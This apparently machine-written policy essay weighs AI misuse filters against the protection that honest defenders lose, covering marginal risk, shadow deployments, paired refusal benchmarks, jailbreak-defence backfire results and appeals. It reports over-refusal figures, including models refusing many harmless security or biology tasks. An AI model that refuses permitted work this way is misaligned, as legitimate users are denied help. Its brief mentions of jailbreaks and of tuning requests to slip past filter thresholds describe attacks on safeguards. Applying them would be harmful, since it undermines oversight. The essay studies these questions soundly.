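Landolt and colleagues disagree with Commey less than it seems, since a defender-first period is also the best option under Commey's baseline values. But they assume that the attacker stays a generation behind until the laboratory releases its model. An outside release like GLM-5.2 can end the defender's head start early, and λ represents this risk. Their estimates of each side's abilities also came from a panel of language models, so they are no more reliable than Commey's numbers.

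### Rare catastrophes

An average can hide a very rare disaster that accounts for most of the expected harm. In the earlier invented example, a defender's request is worth $50 and the break-even ratio is 44. If some misuse could cause $10 billion of damage, the filter is worth using if at least one in about 4.5 million attacker requests would cause that damage.

Biological weapons could do far more damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Suppose such an event would cost $10 trillion and a filter's break-even ratio were 5,000. The filter would still be worth using if only one attacker request in 40 million led to the event. It could therefore be justified even if it inconvenienced many honest biologists, like the one who wanted to rewrite a genetics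 program.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure a chance of one in 40 million. Anyone who wants a filter can justify it by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a probability too small to check. The person proposing the filter should at least have to describe step by step how the disaster would happen, and say which step the model makes easier.

Under Anderljung and Hazell's more demanding test, restricting a capability is warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough and there is a targeted way to restrict it. Someone who designs a toxin still has to make it and spread it, and governments already control many of the chemicals involved. The estimate of harm per request should include only the harm that remains despite such controls. A narrow filter on toxin design could pass the test, but a filter that blocks most of biology would probably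 not be targeted enough.

Answering defenders' requests can occasionally have very large benefits too. A blocked question might come from someone trying to keep an attacker out of a power grid, or from a researcher working on a vaccine. An estimate that includes unlikely disasters among the harms but values every defender's request at $50 is biased toward restriction.

### Releases that nobody can undo

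Irreversibility can justify waiting even when release looks good on average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open-weight model has a 90 per cent chance of doing 15 units of net good a year for ten years, and a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of net harm a year. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5 units a year on average, or 35 over the ten years.

Now suppose the developer waits a year, learns whether the model is safe, and releases it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 15 × 9 = 121.5 units on average, much more than immediate release, even though that also had a positive expected value. Offering a hosted version during the first year would be better still, at 125 units, because the provider could switch it off if things went badly.

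This advantage comes entirely from what the developer learns. If it learns nothing during the year, waiting only loses a year of benefits, and 35 units become 31.5. A laboratory that withholds a model should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and when, because needing more time is a weaker reason if nobody is using the time. Anthropic could do this in April, when it was building filters and waiting for repairs.

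Commey handles irreversibility by converting the one-time loss into a yearly one. At a discount rate of 0.35, a permanent loss of 1 unit is equivalent to losing 0.35 units every year. The conversion is useful when a hostile state already has a good enough substitute, as Chinese military intelligence may have had once GLM-5.2 was public. Withholding no longer affects that state, so release is better if, each year, the extra protection and other benefits minus the extra misuse by opportunists exceed 0.35 times the irreversible loss.

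Restrictions can also leave permanent damage. Export-grade encryption persisted for fifteen years after the law that created it ended. Controlled access concentrates a capability in one company, where a theft, a political takeover or a long outage could affect every customer at once. When Commey raised the assumed harm from such failures from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access was the best option fell from 25.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent.

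### Gains and losses that fall on different people

The formula sums gains and losses across everyone, so a large gain for one group can cancel a large loss for another. Those who lose from a filter are often small firms, students and lone developers. Large companies may lose very little, because they can get vetted access. The people who gain are potential victims, such as the bank customers in South Korea, most of whom have never used the model.

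How much protection a blocked user loses also depends on location. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A blocked hospital in a country without such a region would have to send its data abroad or use a small model. It would lose more protection than average because its substitute is worse.

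The simplest remedy is to run the calculation separately for each group before adding the results. A government that thinks losses to poorly protected people matter more can then give those losses more weight. If 80 per cent of the loss in the worked example fell on small organisations, and the government counted their losses double, the break-even ratio would rise from 44 to 80. Reasonable people will choose different weights, but they can see where they disagree.

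A provider's decision to restrict or release a model is poor evidence about the net effect on everyone else, because the provider's interests may differ from theirs. Commey notes that a laboratory earns money from controlled access whether or not it makes anyone safer, and is not harmed when excluded defenders lose protection. That can lead to too much restriction. A laboratory may restrict too little if releasing a model gains it market share while misuse harms other people.

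### Marginal risk and its critics

The bracket in the formula lowers a filter's estimated benefit when attackers have good alternatives. The same reasoning appears in AI policy as *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns it into a procedure for open-weight models. An analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could address the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

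They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In one of their own examples, open models had made it much easier to create fake sexual images of particular people, and good defences were hard to find. In another, the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

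That second judgement dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to find flaws automatically. By late 2026, attackers were running whole campaigns with the help of open-weight models, so the analysis would have to be redone. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their procedure does not weigh risks against benefits or include the losses from not releasing a model, so it can be used to estimate the harm side of the net effect but not the loss of protection.

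The main objection concerns the baseline. A developer can compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. It warns that with the second baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If 20 successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, no single increase looks alarming, but the final risk is 2.65 times the original.

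*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the practice of comparing each open-weight model release with the previous one as a "slippery slope". Percentages can also mislead, because a small increase in a common harm can be worse than a large increase in a rare one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than the same rise in shark attack deaths.

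Comparing a model with a competitor's raises further problems. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks mentioned such comparisons. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

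Williams and colleagues think such comparisons are hard to make because companies know little about each other's safeguards. Even an accurate comparison would justify weaker safeguards against misuse only if attackers knew about the rival model, could switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. The suspect in the South Korean bank attacks used several models, so attackers can gain from using more than one. And if every company is allowed to match the least careful one, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

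The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole idea of marginal risk because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. If three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.2 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if there were only two developers. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though all three would be behaving terribly.

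These objections are strong when marginal risk is used to decide how much danger is acceptable, but weaker when it is used to predict what a particular filter will do. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, a filter prevents little harm, however worrying the total risk is. An estimate of the filter's effect should therefore take into account the tools available now, while a judgement about total risk needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons.

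The available tools keep changing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm a model will do, since people may later retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. Commey would reopen a release decision whenever a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, users are found to have removed the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

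## Testing the estimate before and after a restriction

An estimate of net effect relies on figures that are often guesses at first. A developer can measure some of them before blocking anyone, but can measure others, such as how many users leave, only after the restriction takes effect.

### Running the filter without blocking anyone

The easiest test is a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter runs on real requests and records what it would have blocked, while users get their answers as usual. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A quick first check sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more thorough classifier. The whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000.

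That rate combines correct and mistaken refusals. To separate them, experts have to label a sample of the requests without knowing what the filter decided. They also have to look for missed attacks by reading some of the requests the filter would have allowed. This takes much longer because attacks are rare. If one allowed request in 10,000 is harmful, an expert who reads 1,000 allowed requests will usually find no harmful ones.

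The rate also has to cover the right users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in under 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) explains that this figure includes correct blocks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for a false-positive rate and complained of seeing far more blocks on routine defensive prompts. Both accounts can be true if security work is a small share of all sessions. Suppose security work makes up 5 per cent of sessions, 4 per cent of all sessions trigger a fallback, and four-fifths of those fallbacks occur in security work. The filter then interrupts 3.2 / 5 = 64 per cent of security sessions.

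Small errors in the rate can matter too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes an email filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate messages, which sends analysts 500 a day. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, they get 750. The paper studies *conformal calibration*, a way of choosing a filter's threshold that limits how often it flags legitimate messages. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score, and experts have labelled 999 requests as legitimate. The developer sorts the scores of those requests from low to high and blocks only requests that score above the 990th. The next legitimate request then has at most a 1 per cent chance of being blocked.

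This guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the labelled ones. It can fail during a break-in, when defenders' prompts suddenly contain much more attack code. A shadow deployment also can't show where blocked users would go or how attackers would adapt to the filter.

### Matched attack and defence tasks

Real traffic contains few confirmed attacks, so the developer also needs prepared tasks, some harmful and some legitimate but similar. *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen biological sequences, shows why both kinds are necessary. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent and 6.6 per cent. A test using only toxins would have missed Sonnet's much higher refusal rate on harmless sequences. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces another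 paired test, which measures both capability and caution.

A paired test requires someone to decide which tasks a model ought to refuse. Two frameworks published in 2026 offer ways to do this for cybersecurity.

The first, which Linder and colleagues published in February, rates a request's technical content on five criteria and ignores what the user says about its purpose. Their example is the request described earlier to take probable password files from a company's cloud storage and erase the activity logs.

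| Criterion | What it measures | Scale | Rating of the cloud request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | 4 levels, from almost none to nearly all | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | 5 levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | 4 levels, from non-expert to over ten years' experience | Low to moderate |
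| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | 4 levels, from negligible to essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | 5 levels, from extremely rare to extremely common | Low |

The first three criteria estimate what an attacker would gain. An answer is more dangerous if it does more of the attacker's work, enables a more harmful attack and replaces more expertise. Benefit and frequency estimate the value to defenders, and complexity also counts here because an expert answer can help a less skilled defender. Linder and colleagues judge danger one answer at a time because a few attacks cause most of the harm, but they add up the benefit over all users.

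The five criteria do not set how much benefit outweighs a given risk. Each developer writes its own rules, and the researchers compare three examples. The strictest policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, so it would refuse the cloud request. It also refuses a request to review a file of internet address settings and suggest safer ones, because the risk was medium. Experts rated that request as contributing almost nothing to an attack and having significant defensive benefit. The two policies that use all five criteria allow it.

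These comparisons show that the choice of rules matters, but they don't test whether the framework leads to good decisions. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from the security company behind the research, calls the framework a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. A useful test would be to ask experts who did not design the framework which requests they would allow, then compare their answers with its results.

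Under the second framework, which Jones and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, an AI agent should decide whether to help with an attack mainly by examining the target system. It should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always accept obvious practice targets. In all other cases, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge include most security work, the decision depends on context.

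They also propose a score for how useful an agent is to a security team:

U = P × (1 − R)

P is the share of practice tasks the agent completes when the target is on the user's own machine. R is the share it refuses when the same harmless pages appear under a real organisation's web address. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash 24 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 13 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex scored zero because they refused everything. Nemotron Super, an open-weight model, refused only 3 per cent but scored 2 per cent because it could rarely complete the tasks.

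A high score does not mean that a model has good judgement. When the researchers placed realistic pages within real organisations' websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at most 5 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent, the most of any model, but it also refused every harmless task. None of the eight models was both useful on the practice targets and cautious on the realistic ones, so a developer should report both results.

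Linder and colleagues' ratings can be applied to a piece of code or a log, where there may be no live target to examine. They work less well for an agent acting on a live system, because it may be unclear from the wording of a request whether the system is real. Jones and colleagues' approach addresses that problem, but its absolute ban would stop a hospital's own security team from testing the hospital. Neither framework provides a way to establish that a user has permission.

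### When defences backfire

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six small open-weight models. They counted how often each pairing of model and defence answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones and solved ordinary problems. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the answers, and the researchers checked 200 by hand.

These are some of the results for the model Mistral 7B:

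| Defence | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused | Ordinary requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Self-Defend: the model first checks the request for harm | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |
| PriorityGoal: instructions put safety first | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard: another model checks the answer | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% |
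| PPL: a filter blocks improbable text | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful answers but made the model almost useless. PriorityGoal was a much better compromise on Mistral, but on a Llama model it raised the share of harmful requests accepted from 7.5 to 25.6 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on someone else's model will work as well on their own.

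In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PPL refused 43 to 45 per cent of ordinary requests on all six models, and on Mistral it stopped almost none of the harmful ones. These results are a strong argument against their recommendation of PPL as often the safest default for general assistants. They recommend it because it hardly affects accuracy on maths and reasoning tests, but a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed both problems.

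The exact rates are weak evidence about the hosted models of 2026, which are far more capable and have different filters. The prompts were also general and in English, not security tasks.

Anthropic's paired releases allow a similar comparison on a leading model, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In a software vendor's blog post, Kelly reports Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands. Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent, so the stricter safeguards reduced the number of tasks Fable completed by about one-twelfth. The scores do not measure how much misuse the safeguards prevented.

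### Defenders doing whole jobs

A count of refusals may overstate or understate the loss, because a person can reword a blocked question, use another tool or ask a colleague. The student competition study by Campbell and colleagues has this problem. To measure the loss directly, researchers would have to give working defenders a complete job, such as removing an intruder from a test network, and randomly assign some to the filtered model and others to the same model with fewer restrictions. Both groups should be free to switch to an open-weight model, as they could at work.

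Researchers already run trials like this to study misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One study had eight participants, and another had 57 novices, who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. Such a gain is called *uplift*, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term applies to beneficial gains too.

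The main obstacle is the time and labour a trial requires. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that researchers have to watch participants directly, and that trials are slow while AI systems change quickly. It suggests having at least 100 people in the AI group to detect a success that occurs about 1 per cent of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

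Trials with defenders can be smaller because every participant produces a completion time. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²,

where σ is the usual spread in completion times and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If times vary by about four hours, a two-hour delay requires 64 people in each group and a one-hour delay requires 256.

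A trial should include real attack commands and malware in an isolated network, because the material has to be as alarming as Hugging Face's logs were. A trial can measure how much time and protection defenders lose, but not how many attackers the filter stops.

### Releasing in stages with a comparison group

A developer can introduce a filter for some customers first and compare them with others who don't have it yet. The customers should be assigned at random, because otherwise the groups may differ in ways that affect the result. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software before extending its cybersecurity abilities to more defenders, but those partners already had unusually strong security teams. A difference between them and everyone else could be due to the teams rather than the model.

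The developer should assign whole organisations, rather than individual users, to the more or less restricted group, since colleagues share accounts and advice. It can then compare how often each group retries a request, cancels its subscription or leaves a security task unfinished. The comparison is less informative about attackers, who can open accounts until one lands in the less restricted group. A developer also can't responsibly switch off protection against ransomware for half its customers, but it can safely run the experiment on requests it already considers low-risk and blocks only as a precaution.

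The right comparison depends on the decision being judged. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public without filters, so users would have had only Opus. This is a good defence of releasing Fable with filters, but showing that the filters had to be so broad would require comparing them with narrower ones.

Anthropic changed its biology filter in stages but has not described a comparison group. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. In tests announced on 7 August, the new filter sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

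Users can help measure a filter if they know when it has acted. Fable 5 at first reduced the quality of some answers without telling developers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic reversed this within two days and began returning, with each refusal, a reason that software could record. Staged release leaves time to undo a mistake. Vaughan (2026), in a personal blog post, describes false alarms in the safety system of OpenAI's coding tool and an emergency rollback within four days.

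### Time to patch and time to contain

After the restriction takes effect, the most useful measures for defenders are how long they take to fix a flaw and how long they take to stop an intruder. Both have to account for cases that are still unresolved. If defenders fix 20 of 100 flaws in an average of 14 days and the other 80 are still open after 90 days, the 14-day average is misleading because it leaves out most of the flaws.

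A comparison group is still necessary because tools improve. Suppose teams under a restriction cut their average time to contain an attack from ten hours to nine, while similar teams without it go from ten to six. The restricted teams got faster, but their average would probably have been three hours shorter without the restriction.

These measures show whether protection changed, but they take months to collect, and serious intrusions are so rare that a single case can distort an average. The regulator also needs to track successful attacks, including how often attackers use a flaw before anyone fixes it. If containment slows by an hour but break-ins fall by half, the restriction may still be worthwhile.

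### Rules that make someone act on the results

A developer can run all these tests and ignore the results. Outsiders therefore need ways to challenge a restriction, starting with public consultation before it takes effect. The US government withdrew its 2015 draft rule on hacking tools after receiving nearly 300 comments. In July 2026, Anthropic published detailed lists of what Fable 5's cyber filter should and should not block and invited feedback. However, the filter was already in use.

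An appeal lets a user get a mistake corrected. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work even for approved users, so vetted users still need a way to appeal. Appeals also give the developer labelled examples, though mostly from people patient enough to complain.

Responders need a faster way to get access. A provider could register companies in advance and give them a temporary pass during an attack. The pass could cover log analysis and taking malware apart, which Anthropic already classes as benign, but not building exploits. It could expire after three days, with a review afterwards. These limits would restrict what an attacker could do with a stolen pass. Anthropic has said it is creating a round-the-clock team to monitor reports of jailbreaks, and a similar service could help responders who are blocked.

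Published error rates would let customers compare providers if the terms were clearly defined. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60 per cent cut in false positives, whereas Axios described a similar figure as a drop in interventions, a count that would include correct blocks. A useful report would give the share of legitimate security requests that were blocked, with separate figures for tasks such as malware analysis and hardening.

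An expiry date on a restriction forces whoever imposed it to justify it again. Under US copyright law, the exemptions expire every three years while the ban continues, so researchers have to keep making their case. An AI restriction could instead end automatically unless the provider or regulator shows that it still prevents more harm than it causes.

The rule should also state in advance what result would end it. Anthropic's policy on finding flaws comes close. The company aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot, but considers it beneficial to allow this once many models can find them. With Fable 5.1, it later allowed all users to look for flaws in source code. A firmer policy would name the comparison models, the test and the score at which the block ends.

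### Whether anyone has to count protection loss

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. These tests don't measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. Anthropic tests over-refusal separately and found it rare, but it ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable 5.1's extra filters.

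Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks also considers only the danger from attackers, not the number of legitimate requests that a fix would block. Reviewers can raise a severity level but not lower it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, so it would probably have scored very low, yet the fix made Fable 5 block more harmless requests.

The commitments Anthropic made to the government in June have the same gap, because they do not mention measuring mistaken blocks. The government researchers who test new safeguards could measure these blocks with little extra effort by adding legitimate tasks to their tests.

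### Secrecy, gaming and delay

A government may be unable to explain the harm a restriction prevents without revealing what it knows about a threat, but the loss to defenders is usually not secret. A provider can count the malware analysis requests it blocks without seeing any intelligence. A government can let reviewers with security clearance assess the secret evidence, as the National Research Council's committee did in 1996.

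Attackers who know a filter's exact threshold could also adjust a request until it passes, and a provider could train its filter to do well on a public test without improving it elsewhere. Both are good reasons to keep thresholds and test questions private. They are weaker reasons to hide error rates, which show how often a filter fails on legitimate work but not how to get past it. Anthropic published its lists of blocked activities in July, and by September it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers who find one may not disclose it.

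The most serious objection to testing first is delay, because a month-long shadow deployment leaves a dangerous capability available for a month. Anthropic says that refining its biology filter before releasing Fable 5 would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad filter. That was reasonable because a mistake could have contributed to a biological weapon, although biologists and doctors faced weeks of unnecessary blocks.

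When the danger is urgent, a developer can reverse the shadow test by enforcing the broad filter immediately, running a narrower one in the background, and having experts label the requests on which the two disagree. A government can also act before testing if its order expires soon. After the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models within about two weeks. An order that lapsed after 14 days unless officials produced evidence of what it was preventing would have given them time to investigate.
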